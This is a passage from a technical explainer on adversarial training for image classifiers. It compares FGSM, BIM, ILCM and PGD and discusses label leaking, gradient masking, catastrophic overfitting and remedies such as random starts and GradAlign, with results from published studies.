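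When BIM or ILCM reduces a network's accuracy to less than 10%, that low score remains valid, because a better attack could only find more adversarial examples. The high scores, including the 91.7% under FGSM on CIFAR-10 and the more believable 88.8% under ILCM on MNIST, are upper limits that nobody has checked.

Tramèr and colleagues found the same weakness in a later defence by some of the same researchers, a group of networks trained to disagree with one another. Its developers had tested it with ten BIM steps of ε/10 each, which Tramèr and colleagues considered too few for the attack to reach full strength. The 2018 paper uses the same step-size rule but does not give the number of steps.

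They also saw the effect of weak attacks in training. One of their thirteen cases combined adversarial training with an activation function that disrupts the gradients. Its developers had reported 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a better attack reduced that to 0.16%.

The retest also contradicted the claim that MM-LDA is more robust than adversarially trained networks. Under untargeted 50-step PGD at 8 grey levels, MM-LDA scored 9.7%, compared with 53.9% for the ordinary Resnet-32 trained on PGD examples.

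## Why can training on FGSM fail against stronger attacks?

A network trained on FGSM examples can remain vulnerable to multi-step attacks, and researchers describe three reasons. In label leaking, the altered pixels reveal the true label. In gradient masking, the network's gradients become unreliable for finding adversarial examples, which may also explain MM-LDA's high scores. In catastrophic overfitting, a fairly robust network suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks during training, while its accuracy against FGSM rises sharply.

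### Why a single step can miss the maximum

FGSM moves the image along a straight line in the direction s = sign(g), where g is the gradient of the loss at the original image. After every pixel has moved by t, the loss is approximately

L(x + ts) ≈ L(x) + t · Σ|gᵢ| + ½t² · c

where c is the curvature of the loss along the line. FGSM relies on the middle term alone, which always grows with t. If c is negative, the last term pulls the loss back down. It grows with the square of the distance, so doubling ε quadruples it.

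Suppose a two-class classifier has the loss 0.1 + 8t − 8t² along this line, with t now measured as a fraction of ε.

| Distance moved | Loss | Probability of the true class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| ε/4 | 1.6 | 0.20 |
| ε/2 | 2.1 | 0.12 |
| 3ε/4 | 1.6 | 0.20 |
| ε | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The slope at the original image is 8, so linear extrapolation gives a loss of 8.1 at the end of the FGSM step. The actual loss there is still 0.1, and the classifier is still correct. BIM with steps of ε/4 stops at the halfway point, where the slope is zero, and fools the classifier. FGSM with half the ε would also fool it.

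Each weight update in FGSM training depends only on the loss at the end of the line from the clean input to the FGSM example. Training can make the network robust by flattening the loss along the whole line. But it can also lower the loss at the end without making the network robust, by letting the loss rise along the line and then fall before the end.

The loss has the same shape in real networks. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) finds that in networks with masked gradients, the loss rises sharply near the image and then falls rapidly. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) tracks a WideResNet during FGSM training on CIFAR-10. The network's loss surface has no sharp curvature early in training but develops it later, and by then the average loss is far higher on PGD examples than on FGSM examples.

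### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues discovered label leaking when an ImageNet network they had trained on FGSM examples classified attacked images more accurately than normal ones. The effect did not appear with a single step towards the least likely class, an attack that does not use the true label. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly, with ε in grey levels.

| Attack in training and testing | Normal images | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
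|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 88.7 | 87.0 |
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3 | 72.8 | 73.1 | 73.4 | 72.0 |

An attack has failed if it makes images easier to classify. Kurakin and colleagues believe that FGSM changes an image in such a simple and predictable way that the network learns to recognise the change. Because the change depends on the true label, recognising it reveals the label. They count a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an example made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding example made without it. Label leaking vanished under iterated attacks, presumably because their output is more varied.

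Label leaking is easy to overlook when it affects few images. Kurakin and colleagues retested an MNIST classifier from Goodfellow's 2014 study and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. FGSM caused many more errors than that, so accuracy was still lower on FGSM images than on normal ones.

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" recommends testing with a version of FGSM that replaces the true label with the network's own prediction. This is meant to avoid label leaking, in which a network trained on FGSM learns to infer the true label from the perturbation. But when the network classifies the original image correctly, its prediction is the true label, so both versions of FGSM produce the same image and the test doesn't detect the leak. A step towards the least likely class, or towards a random one, is a safer test.

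Label leaking cannot be the only reason that single-step training fails. The ImageNet network trained with single steps towards the least likely class had no adversarial training examples made with the true label. At ε = 16, its accuracy was about 74% under the single-step attack but 1.5% under ILCM, compared with 0.7% under ILCM for a network without adversarial training.

### Gradient masking

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) examined the same ImageNet network and found that its loss surface curved sharply around the images. They argue that single-step training has at least two very different solutions. In one, no permitted change to an image raises the loss much. In the other, which they call degenerate, some permitted changes do raise it a lot, but a single gradient step does not find them. The training loss is low in both cases, so minimizing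 it does not favor the robust solution.

Several measurements support this account. On an ordinary network, a single-step attack reached about 19% of the loss that an iterated attack reached, but on the adversarially trained network it reached only 7%. The cosine similarity between the changes made by the two attacks fell from 0.13 to 0.02, so they pointed in almost unrelated directions. The gradient's average length was 0.17 in the adversarially trained network, compared with 0.10 in the ordinary one, so the gradient had not vanished.

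Tramèr and colleagues then devised a simple test, an attack that moves each pixel up or down at random by ε/2, computes the gradient at the new point, and takes a gradient-sign step of the remaining ε/2. It needs one backward pass, like FGSM, but its gradient step starts outside the sharply curved region around the image. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet test images that each Inception v3 network misclassified at ε = 16. All the gradient steps target the least likely class.

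| Attack | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6 | 26.6 |
| Random half-step, then gradient half-step | 80.0 | 64.8 |
| Two gradient half-steps | 86.3 | 58.3 |
| One gradient step, computed on a different network | 43.8 | 36.3 |

Attacks on the adversarially trained network worked better when the first half-step went in a random direction than when it followed the gradient. Examples made on another network also fooled it more often than examples made with its own gradients, while the opposite was true of the ordinary network.

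These transferred examples also help to distinguish masking from leaking. Examples made on the adversarially trained network fooled an undefended Inception v4 31.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for examples made on the ordinary Inception v3, so training had made the attack itself weaker. If the network had only learned to recognise the attack's output, that output should still have fooled other networks as often as before.

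### Catastrophic overfitting

The degenerate solution can appear suddenly. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 8 grey levels. Robust accuracy was reasonable until it collapsed within a couple of epochs. The finished network classified 85.2% of normal images correctly, but 0.00% under PGD with 50 steps and 10 random restarts. The paper calls this catastrophic overfitting. Unlike ordinary overfitting, it also destroys robustness on the training images.

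Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, observed the collapse around epoch 23 of 30 in a similar set-up.

| Measurement | Just before | Just after |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Gradient alignment measures how far the gradient keeps its direction within the permitted range. It is the average, over images and random changes η of up to ε per pixel, of

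cos(∇ₓL(x, y), ∇ₓL(x + η, y))

A value of 1 means the gradient points the same way throughout, and a value near 0 means gradients at nearby points are almost perpendicular. If the gradient is constant within the range, FGSM finds the true maximum. Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so a single step was a good approximation. Afterwards, the gradient at the original image gave almost no information about the gradient a short distance away.

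This also explains why FGSM training works at first. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that a sufficiently wide network with a single convolutional layer and random starting weights has an alignment of at least 0.5. Their deep network started at 0.85. Alignment falls only after training has changed the weights in a way that makes the loss surface curved.

The collapse happened even in a network with a single layer of four filters, which are small patterns of weights that the network slides across the image. One filter became an edge detector, which amplifies faint noise, and its weights grew much larger than the others'. Setting this filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

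Researchers still dispute what starts the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports an early sign, a few training examples on which the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it. The title of a more recent paper, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), attributes the collapse to weight drift.

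Catastrophic overfitting is one way a network can suddenly develop gradient masking, so the two explanations are compatible. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* treats a collapsed network as a case of gradient masking, and the alignment figures support this. Label leaking may also contribute, since the 86.7% accuracy under FGSM after the collapse is slightly higher than the 85.2% that Wong and colleagues measured on normal images with nearly the same training recipe.

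### Which test exposes which problem?

| Comparison | Warning sign | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM and normal images | higher accuracy under FGSM | label leaking |
| FGSM and one step towards the least likely class | much lower accuracy under the second attack | label leaking |
| FGSM at two values of ε on one network | higher accuracy at the larger ε | label leaking or gradient masking |
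| FGSM and a random half-step followed by a gradient half-step | much lower accuracy under the second attack | gradient masking |
| The network's own FGSM examples and those from another network | lower accuracy on the transferred examples | gradient masking |
| FGSM and many-step PGD | accuracy near zero under PGD | any of the three |
| PGD accuracy after each epoch | sudden fall | catastrophic overfitting |

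Many-step PGD is the most important test because it shows whether the robustness is real, but it does not identify the cause. Testing with FGSM alone reveals very little. In their 2020 paper on adaptive attacks, Tramèr and colleagues consider FGSM results useful only as a possible sign of gradient masking, particularly when FGSM finds adversarial examples that multi-step attacks miss.

### What happened to the 2018 networks?

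Catastrophic overfitting is a plausible explanation for the 88.2% and 91.7% that Pang and colleagues reported under FGSM on CIFAR-10, which are close to the 86.7% in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's collapsed network. The corresponding ε values, about 31 and 51 grey levels, are far above 6, the largest at which FGSM training without a random start avoided collapse in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments. The network trained at ε = 0.04 scored 24.4%, so it had probably not collapsed, although 0.04 is also above 6 grey levels. Wong and colleagues report that the learning rate and number of epochs influence whether collapse happens, and the 2018 fine-tuning used a low, constant rate.

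FGSM fooled the HAT network, which was trained on many values of ε, less often at ε = 0.12 than at 0.04. A step that overshoots the peak of the loss would explain this result. Label leaking would also explain it, because a larger ε makes the attack's pattern easier to recognise.

The main objection to the masking explanation is that Pang and colleagues seem to have generated their training examples in advance. Stored images do not change with the network's gradients, so bending the loss surface would not make them easier to classify. Ensemble adversarial training uses this property by taking some of its examples from other, fixed networks. On ImageNet, it reduced the worst error on transferred examples from 40.8% to about 34%, but attackers who knew the weights could still fool the network with random-start or iterated attacks.

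Label leaking can occur with stored examples because they still contain a pattern that depends on the true label. It would explain the high scores only if FGSM leaves a similar pattern when it attacks the fine-tuned network, which is possible but uncertain. Catastrophic overfitting is therefore the most likely explanation if Pang and colleagues regenerated the examples during fine-tuning, but label leaking is a serious alternative if they used stored ones.

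A few missing measurements would help decide between the possible explanations. The plain network classified 92.9% of normal images correctly, so if fine-tuning at ε = 0.20 lowered this by more than about 1.2 points, the fine-tuned network would be more accurate under FGSM (91.7%) than on normal images, as in label leaking. Fifty-step PGD on the two networks would show whether any of the robustness was real, and would take about 16 minutes per network at the 1.9 milliseconds per step that the group measured for FGSM. A single step towards the least likely class would then help distinguish leaking from masking, and PGD tests on copies saved during fine-tuning would show whether robustness had collapsed suddenly.

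### A random start and the size of the step

Wong and colleagues found that a small change to FGSM could prevent the collapse at ε = 8. Their version moves each pixel by a random amount between −ε and ε, takes a gradient-sign step of size α, then clips the total change to ε. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results under the same PGD test as before, with sizes in grey levels.

| Training attack | Normal images (%) | Under PGD (%) |
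|---|---|---|
| No random start, α = 8 | 85.2 | 0.0 |
| No random start, α = 8, early stopping | 71.1 | 38.9 |
| Random start, α = 8 | 85.3 | 44.0 |
| Random start, α = 10 | 83.8 | 46.1 |
| Random start, α = 16 | 86.1 | 0.0 |
| 7-step PGD | 82.5 | 50.7 |

Training with α = 10 took 12 minutes, compared with 69 for PGD. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, random-start FGSM came even closer to PGD training, with 88.8% accuracy under a PGD attack compared with 89.9% for PGD training. For small MNIST networks at ε = 0.1, Wong and colleagues also calculated robustness exactly instead of relying on an attack, and found 96.8% with FGSM training and 96.7% with PGD training.

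The way the random start is drawn affects robustness. Tramèr and colleagues had already trained an MNIST network on their own random-start attack, which begins by moving every pixel up or down by the same amount. The network classified over 90% of images correctly under that attack but only 18.0% under 20-step PGD. When Wong and colleagues repeated this training ten times, robust accuracy averaged 34.6% and varied widely between runs. Wong and colleagues' own version averaged 86.2% and varied by less than a percentage point.

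They suggested that a random start works because it gives the network more varied examples. Plain FGSM changes nearly every pixel by exactly ε, so the network never trains on smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running 10-step PGD and then pushing every pixel's change out to −ε or ε. Training on these examples gave 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD, so the variety made no difference.

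Their alternative explanation is that a random start makes the total change smaller, and the straight-line approximation is better over a shorter distance. The random move and the gradient step partly cancel, which gives a root-mean-square change per pixel of

√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

With ε = 8, the size of the change is 6.5 for α = 8, 7.1 for α = 10 and 8.0 for α = 16. At α = 16, the random start no longer shortens the change, and training collapsed again. To check whether the random start helps by shortening the change, Andriushchenko and Flammarion used plain FGSM with a step of 7 and no randomness. With early stopping in all cases, robust accuracy was 45.4%, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for a full step of 8.

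A random start only delays the problem until ε is larger. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, FGSM training with a random start worked up to ε = 9, but robust accuracy was 0% at ε = 10. With early stopping, it reached 22.2% at ε = 16, compared with 30.7% for 10-step PGD training. On ImageNet at ε = 6, robustness fell after three epochs with the random start but not with plain FGSM, though they did not repeat that run with other random seeds.

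### Alignment, noise and early stopping

GradAlign, the remedy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose, discourages the network from bending its loss surface. It adds a penalty to the training loss,

λ · (1 − cos(∇ₓL(x, y), ∇ₓL(x + η, y)))

where η is a random change within the limit and λ sets the strength of the penalty. FGSM training with this penalty did not collapse even at ε = 32, or when they extended training to 200 epochs. The drawback is time. The weight update has to differentiate an expression that already contains gradients, so training takes about three times as long as with FGSM alone.

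N-FGSM, a faster method, adds more noise by drawing the random start from a range wider than ε. It also removes the clipping, as *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) describes. Its success is hard to reconcile with the idea that shorter changes prevent the collapse, because with a gradient step of ε and no clipping, this noise makes the root-mean-square change larger than ε.

Training may still collapse with early stopping, but the network is saved as it was just before the collapse. Wong and colleagues ran 5-step PGD on a single batch of training images after each epoch and stopped training when accuracy dropped suddenly. The check takes almost no time, but the saved network has had less training. In their table, early stopping raised accuracy under PGD from zero to 38.9% and lowered accuracy on normal images from 85.2% to 71.1%.

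Other methods adjust the attack for each image. *SORA* describes one that sets the step size based on how closely the starting noise matches the direction of the gradient.

### How close is single-step training to PGD in 2026?

On CIFAR-10, the best single-step methods now come within half a percentage point of multi-step training. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared over twenty fast methods using the same code, a ResNet-18 and 100 epochs of training. They tested with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that needs no tuning, and averaged three runs. Their ε is presumably 8 grey levels, the typical value for CIFAR-10, since the PGD result is close to the roughly 50% that earlier work found at that setting.

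| Training method | Normal images (%) | Under AutoAttack (%) | Points below PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2 | 37.3 | 13.2 | 33 |
| FGSM with random start | 77.7 | 43.1 | 7.4 | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6 | 47.8 | 2.7 | 32 |
| GradAlign | 79.4 | 48.0 | 2.5 | 94 |
| LIET | 80.7 | 50.0 | 0.5 | 43 |
| NuAT | 81.0 | 50.1 | 0.4 | 49 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4 | 50.5 | – | 117 |

NuAT penalises the network when its outputs change too much under noise. LIET removes label information during training, which is further evidence that label leaking and catastrophic overfitting may be connected.

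Pan and Yao also list PGD training without weight averaging, a technique that smooths the weights over many updates. It scored 44.3%, and several single-step methods easily beat it. The PGD version in the table is the fairer comparison because it uses weight averaging, as the single-step methods do.

Plain FGSM avoids a score near zero here because Pan and Yao in effect used early stopping. For every method, they kept the copy of the network with the highest accuracy under 10-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images. FGSM with a random start was still unreliable, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points between runs, compared with 0.4 for N-FGSM.

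One result suggests that even 50-step PGD can miss a failure. Over three runs, ELLE, a method that encourages a straighter loss surface, averaged 47.2% accuracy under 50-step PGD (standard deviation 8.8 points) and 32.5% under AutoAttack (standard deviation 25.3 points). If two of the runs gave similar results, the third would have scored about 37% under PGD and only about 3% under AutoAttack.

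## What do more steps and the least-likely class add?

Training on multi-step attacks makes networks robust to multi-step attacks, and most of the benefit comes within about ten steps. Kurakin and colleagues found no benefit from training on iterated examples on ImageNet in 2016, which seems to contradict this, but the next year Mądry and colleagues reported that PGD training worked well on MNIST and moderately well on CIFAR-10. Aiming the attack at the least likely class helped in single-step training on ImageNet, but there is little evidence that it helps in multi-step training.

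### A failure on ImageNet and a success on smaller images

Kurakin and colleagues report briefly that training on examples from iterated attacks took a lot of computation, did not make the network robust and significantly lowered its accuracy on normal images. They give no figures and do not say which attack they used or for how many steps. They suggest that a much larger network might be necessary.

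Mądry and colleagues report their results in detail. The table gives the percentage of test images that their PGD-trained networks classified correctly.

| Test | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images | 98.8 | 87.3 |
| FGSM | 95.6 | 56.1 |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2 | 50.0 |
| Strongest PGD attack | 89.3 | 45.8 |
| PGD on Carlini and Wagner's loss | 94.0 | 46.8 |

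The strongest attack on MNIST used 100 steps and 20 random restarts, and on CIFAR-10 it used 20 steps.

The MNIST result is weak evidence for PGD training, because a much simpler defense works about as well. Tramèr and colleagues point out that over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. When they rounded every pixel to 0 or 1 before classification, a network without adversarial training misclassified at most 11.4% of images under an iterated attack, which made it about as robust as the PGD-trained one. Rounding offers no such shortcut on CIFAR-10, so the 45.8% there is better evidence for PGD training.

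The two studies differ in several ways. The ImageNet column describes the general procedure because Kurakin et al. list no separate settings for the iterated runs.

| | ImageNet, 2016 | MNIST, 2017 | CIFAR-10, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Inception v3 | two convolutional layers | Resnet, ten times the usual width |
| Classes | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| ε in grey levels | random, up to 16, about 6 on average | about 77 | 8 |
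| Adversarial share of the loss | about 23% | 100% | 100% |
| Random start | no | yes | yes |
| Generation | online | online | online |

Online generation cannot explain the conflict, because both teams used it.

### Does the random start matter?

BIM starts from the original image, while PGD first adds a random amount between −ε and ε to every pixel:

x₀ = x + u, with each uᵢ drawn from −ε to ε

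xᵢ = clip(xᵢ₋₁ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ₋₁, y)))

The step size α is usually large enough for the steps to add up to more than ε, so that a pixel that starts at a bad value can still move to a better one. On CIFAR-10, with an ε of 8 grey levels, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2 levels, 14 in total. The permitted range is 16 levels wide, so a few pixels that start at one edge may not reach the other.

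The toy classifier shows how the starting point can affect the result. At ε = 0.2, BIM ended at (0.7, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3) with a true-label loss of 1.07, and ILCM ended at (0.3, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3) with a true-label loss of 1.00. Both points are local peaks of that loss. At the ILCM point, the gradient for pixel 1 is −0.04, so raising the pixel slightly would lower the loss, even though raising it to 0.7 leads to the higher peak. A PGD run that starts close enough to the lower peak stays there. A random start can therefore give a worse example than BIM, but it also gives the network different examples each time the image comes up in training.

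In practice the difference seems small. Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2020), in *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples*, trained networks on BIM and PGD examples with the same number and size of steps. They also used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The table gives the networks' accuracy under PGD.

| Dataset | ε | Trained on BIM (%) | Trained on PGD (%) |
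|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.2 | 70.6 | 69.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 grey levels | 46.8 | 46.7 |

The largest gap appeared when Liu and colleagues tested the Fashion-MNIST networks against BIM, where the BIM-trained network scored 69.7% and the PGD-trained one 64.6%. They report no repeated runs, so this gap could be due to chance. But nothing in their results suggests that multi-step training needs a random start, although one can prevent a collapse in single-step training. The missing random start therefore probably doesn't explain the failure on ImageNet.

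### Network size, the mix of images and ε

Network size affects how well adversarial training works. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small MNIST networks on PGD examples, the networks learned to give the same answer for every image, although networks that small could learn to classify normal images accurately. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues used single-step examples to train versions of Inception v3 with half to twice the usual number of filters. Larger networks were generally more robust to iterated attacks, but even the largest remained far less accurate under them than on normal images. The experiment does not show what a larger network would gain from training on iterated examples.

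On CIFAR-10, a small network can become fairly robust to PGD, but with much lower accuracy on normal images than a large one. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained an eight-layer network on 10-step PGD examples at ε = 8 grey levels. It scored 40.0% under 20-step PGD, about six points below the wide Resnet of Mądry and colleagues. On normal images it was 21 points below, at 66.3% compared with 87.3%. This resembles one of the two problems on ImageNet, where iterated training also lowered accuracy on normal images.

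The effect of the share of adversarial images is harder to judge, because Kurakin and colleagues again tested it only with single-step examples. Raising the number of adversarial images in a batch of 32 from 16 to 32 raised accuracy at ε = 16 from 75.4% to 75.8% and lowered accuracy on normal images from 77.6% to 76.3%. The share may matter more with iterated examples, which are harder to classify. If they supply only 23% of the loss, a network can reach a fairly low total loss by doing well on normal images and badly on adversarial ones.

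The value of ε and the dataset probably contributed too. ImageNet has many near-identical classes that are easy to confuse, and the ImageNet network faced changes of up to 16 grey levels, twice the limit on CIFAR-10. But Shafahi and colleagues' 2-step PGD training showed that multi-step training can work on ImageNet at some values of ε.

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), two of whom were on the 2016 team, trained Inception v3 on PGD examples in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, using 50 workers with 32 images each and three workers in reserve. They say that nobody had previously scaled this kind of training to ImageNet, which suggests that they did not regard the 2016 attempt as a test of it. That attempt most likely failed because of some combination of network size, the mix of images and the difficulty of ImageNet, but nobody can separate these causes without figures from it.

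### Why the 2018 BIM results are weak evidence

Pang and colleagues' fine-tuned networks from 2018 also did badly with BIM, but Liu and colleagues' results show that BIM itself was not the cause. Liu and colleagues' BIM-trained MNIST network scored 93.8% under BIM at ε = 0.3, whereas the 2018 networks scored at most 10.5% at ε = 0.20. On CIFAR-10, their network scored 46.8% at 8 grey levels, compared with 7.0% at about 10 in 2018.

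The most important difference is probably that Pang and colleagues seem to have generated their examples in advance. Iterated examples depend heavily on the exact weights of the network they were made for. Kurakin and colleagues measured this on ImageNet by testing examples that fooled one Inception v3 network on a second one, which differed only in its random starting weights and training order. At ε = 16, the second network misclassified 56% of the FGSM examples, 46% of the BIM examples and 13% of the ILCM examples. Fine-tuning changes a network less than training a new one, so the examples in the 2018 study would have lost their effect more slowly. But the ranking suggests that stored examples lose their effect fastest for ILCM and slowest for FGSM.

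The step size may also have weakened the attack, because r steps of ε/r leave no spare distance to make up for a step in the wrong direction. Liu and colleagues took seven steps of ε/4 on CIFAR-10, which leaves room to correct such a step. On Fashion-MNIST, they found that PGD training with 30 steps of ε/30 could produce a much less robust network than training with 30 steps of ε/10. They suspect that the smaller steps cannot undo an unhelpful random start. BIM has no random start, so this problem would have affected the 2018 networks less.

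### Aiming at the least likely class

Kurakin and colleagues compared several single-step attacks as sources of training examples on ImageNet. The table shows accuracy after 90,000 training steps. The test attack is FGSM, and ε is in grey levels.

| Training attack | Normal images (%) | ε = 2 (%) | ε = 16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 40.7 | 36.7 |
| FGSM | 74.9 | 79.3 | 83.2 |
| FGSM with the predicted label | 76.4 | 43.2 | 40.0 |
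| One step towards a random class | 76.4 | 73.0 | 72.5 |
| One step towards the least likely class | 76.3 | 72.9 | 72.2 |

Label leaking inflates the results in the FGSM row, so the two targeted attacks gave the best credible results. Targeting a random class worked as well as targeting the least likely one, so choosing the least likely class added no benefit here.

Keeping the true label out of the attack does not seem to be enough either, since training on FGSM with the predicted label gave almost no robustness. This is puzzling, because the true-label and predicted-label versions of FGSM produce the same image whenever the network classifies the original image correctly. Kurakin and colleagues do not explain the difference.

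Using a different label may not completely prevent label leaking. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports higher accuracy on attacked images than on normal ones even when the attack did not use true labels. It finds that gradients at different points are slightly negatively correlated for some small values of ε. A step meant to raise the loss would then lower it, making the image easier to classify without any label hidden in it.

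Using a target class does not make single-step training robust to stronger attacks either. Kurakin and colleagues found that training on single steps towards the least likely class lowered accuracy under BIM from 25.9% to 23.2% at ε = 16. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this weakness to gradient masking. They trained a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, in the same way and found a milder version of the problem. The network misclassified 21.4% of images after one step towards the least likely class and 41.6% after two half-size steps, compared with 50.7% and 69.9% without adversarial training.

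For multi-step training, the main concern is that the least likely class may be too hard to reach. The difference shows up in the directions in which the two attacks move. BIM follows the gradient of the loss on the true class y, which can be written as

Σⱼ≠y pⱼ · (∇Zⱼ − ∇Z_y),

where pⱼ is the probability of class j and Zⱼ its logit. The most probable wrong class has the largest weight in this sum, so BIM mostly moves towards the nearest rival. ILCM instead follows

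Σⱼ≠t pⱼ · (∇Z_t − ∇Zⱼ),

where t is the least likely class. While the network is confident in the true class, this is close to ∇Z_t − ∇Z_y, and the attack lowers the true class's logit relative to that of the target. But if some other wrong class takes the lead on the way, ILCM spends much of its effort on lowering that class, which does little to raise the loss on the true label.

Whether this is a disadvantage depends on the network and ε. If the attack reaches its target, the true class has little probability left, so the loss on the true label is high. On an ordinary ImageNet network at ε = 16, Kurakin and colleagues found that ILCM reduced accuracy to 0.7%, compared with 25.9% for BIM. In Pang and colleagues' tests of ordinary networks, ILCM was stronger than BIM on CIFAR-10 but weaker on MNIST. ILCM may succeed partly because a very confident network's gradient for the true label can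 round to zero, as may have happened in MM-LDA.

The disadvantage should be greater on a network that is already robust, because the attack often cannot make such a network predict the least likely class. The only test of this kind is by Mądry and colleagues. Their PGD-trained MNIST network had 92.7% accuracy under a targeted attack with 40 steps and 93.2% under the untargeted one, so the two attacks were about equally strong. However, the researchers do not say which class they targeted.

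These studies do not settle whether ILCM or BIM is the better inner attack. Pang and colleagues trained networks on both, but tested each network only against the attack it was trained on. Kurakin and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted training only with single-step attacks, and Liu and colleagues used no targeted attacks. The evidence for ILCM as an inner attack is therefore limited to single-step results and the scores of ILCM-trained networks against ILCM itself.

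### How many steps are enough?

Wang and colleagues measure how close an attack has come to a peak of the loss with a quantity they call the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. For an altered image x′ with loss gradient g, it is

c(x′) = ε · Σ|gᵢ| − Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ) · gᵢ.

The first sum, multiplied by ε, is the most that any permitted change could increase the loss if the loss were linear with gradient g. The second is how much the current change would increase it under the same assumption. The difference is zero when every pixel has moved the full ε in the direction of its gradient, or when the gradient is zero.

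On the toy classifier with ε = 0.2, FOSC is 0.44 at the original image, 0.30 after the first BIM step and 0 after the second. It is also 0 at the lower peak where ILCM stopped. FOSC therefore shows whether an attack has converged, but not whether it has found the highest peak.

Wang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 10 to 40 PGD steps of ε/6 each and found very similar final robustness. Twelve such steps can move a pixel from one edge of the permitted range to the other, so further steps add little. Step size made more difference. With 20 steps, training worked best with a step size of ε/2 or ε/4, and worse with ε or ε/8.

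Liu and colleagues found that the strength of the attack itself plateaus even earlier. They split ε into 1 to 30 equal BIM steps and compared the error rate for each number of steps with the rate for 30. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the error rate levelled off at around five steps, for both ordinary and BIM-trained networks. This fits Bhat and colleagues' finding that 8 steps gave about the same robust accuracy as 40 on MNIST. The first few steps beyond FGSM's single step are worth the extra computation, but going from 10 to 40 steps makes training several times slower for almost no gain.

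SIM-Adv, a method proposed by Liu and colleagues, also takes several steps but spreads them over several epochs. It stores each altered image and takes one more step from it in the next epoch. On CIFAR-10, each step was ε/2, and the attack started again from the original image after ten epochs. The table compares SIM-Adv with other methods on CIFAR-10. ATDA is a single-step method that trains on FGSM examples and adds a penalty when the network's outputs differ between normal and attacked images.

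| Training method | Normal images (%) | Under 20-step PGD (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATDA | 89.1 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| Free training, 8 repeats | 74.0 | 38.6 | 7.2 |
| SIM-Adv | 77.2 | 43.8 | 7.4 |
| BIM, 7 steps | 80.8 | 46.8 | 30.9 |

SIM-Adv lowered robust accuracy by three points and cut the time by about three quarters. Its stored changes are one epoch old, much older than the 32 training steps at which Bhat and colleagues saw robustness begin to fail. It probably still works because every image also gets a new step against the current weights, and on CIFAR-10 that step is half of ε. On MNIST, SIM-Adv scored 92.9% under PGD, while free training scored 0.7%. Liu and colleagues attribute free training's low score to its full steps of ε, which reach few points other than the corners and edges of the permitted range.

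### Weaker attacks early in training

Strong attacks seem most useful late in training. Wang and colleagues replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs on CIFAR-10, and the final network was more robust than one trained on PGD throughout. They suggest that very hard examples at the start may keep the network from learning useful features.

They then developed dynamic training, which strengthens the attack gradually. It runs PGD on each image only until FOSC falls below a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.5 and falls steadily to zero by epoch 100, so early examples are weak and the last ones are as strong as ten steps allow. The table compares dynamic training with ordinary PGD training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 grey levels.

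| Network | Training | Normal images (%) | 20-step PGD (%) | Carlini and Wagner's loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight layers | PGD | 66.3 | 40.0 | 36.3 |
| Eight layers | Dynamic | 72.2 | 42.4 | 37.3 |
| Wide Resnet | PGD | 87.3 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| Wide Resnet | Dynamic | 85.0 | 48.7 | 47.3 |

The gain is two to three points under PGD but about one point or less under the attack with Carlini and Wagner's loss. On MNIST, it was 0.7 points under PGD. The figures for PGD training on the wide ResNet come from Mądry and colleagues, so small differences in training could account for part of the gap there.

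Wang and colleagues also prove a bound on how well the outer minimisation converges. After T training steps, the average squared gradient of the adversarial loss is at most

A/√T + B · δ,

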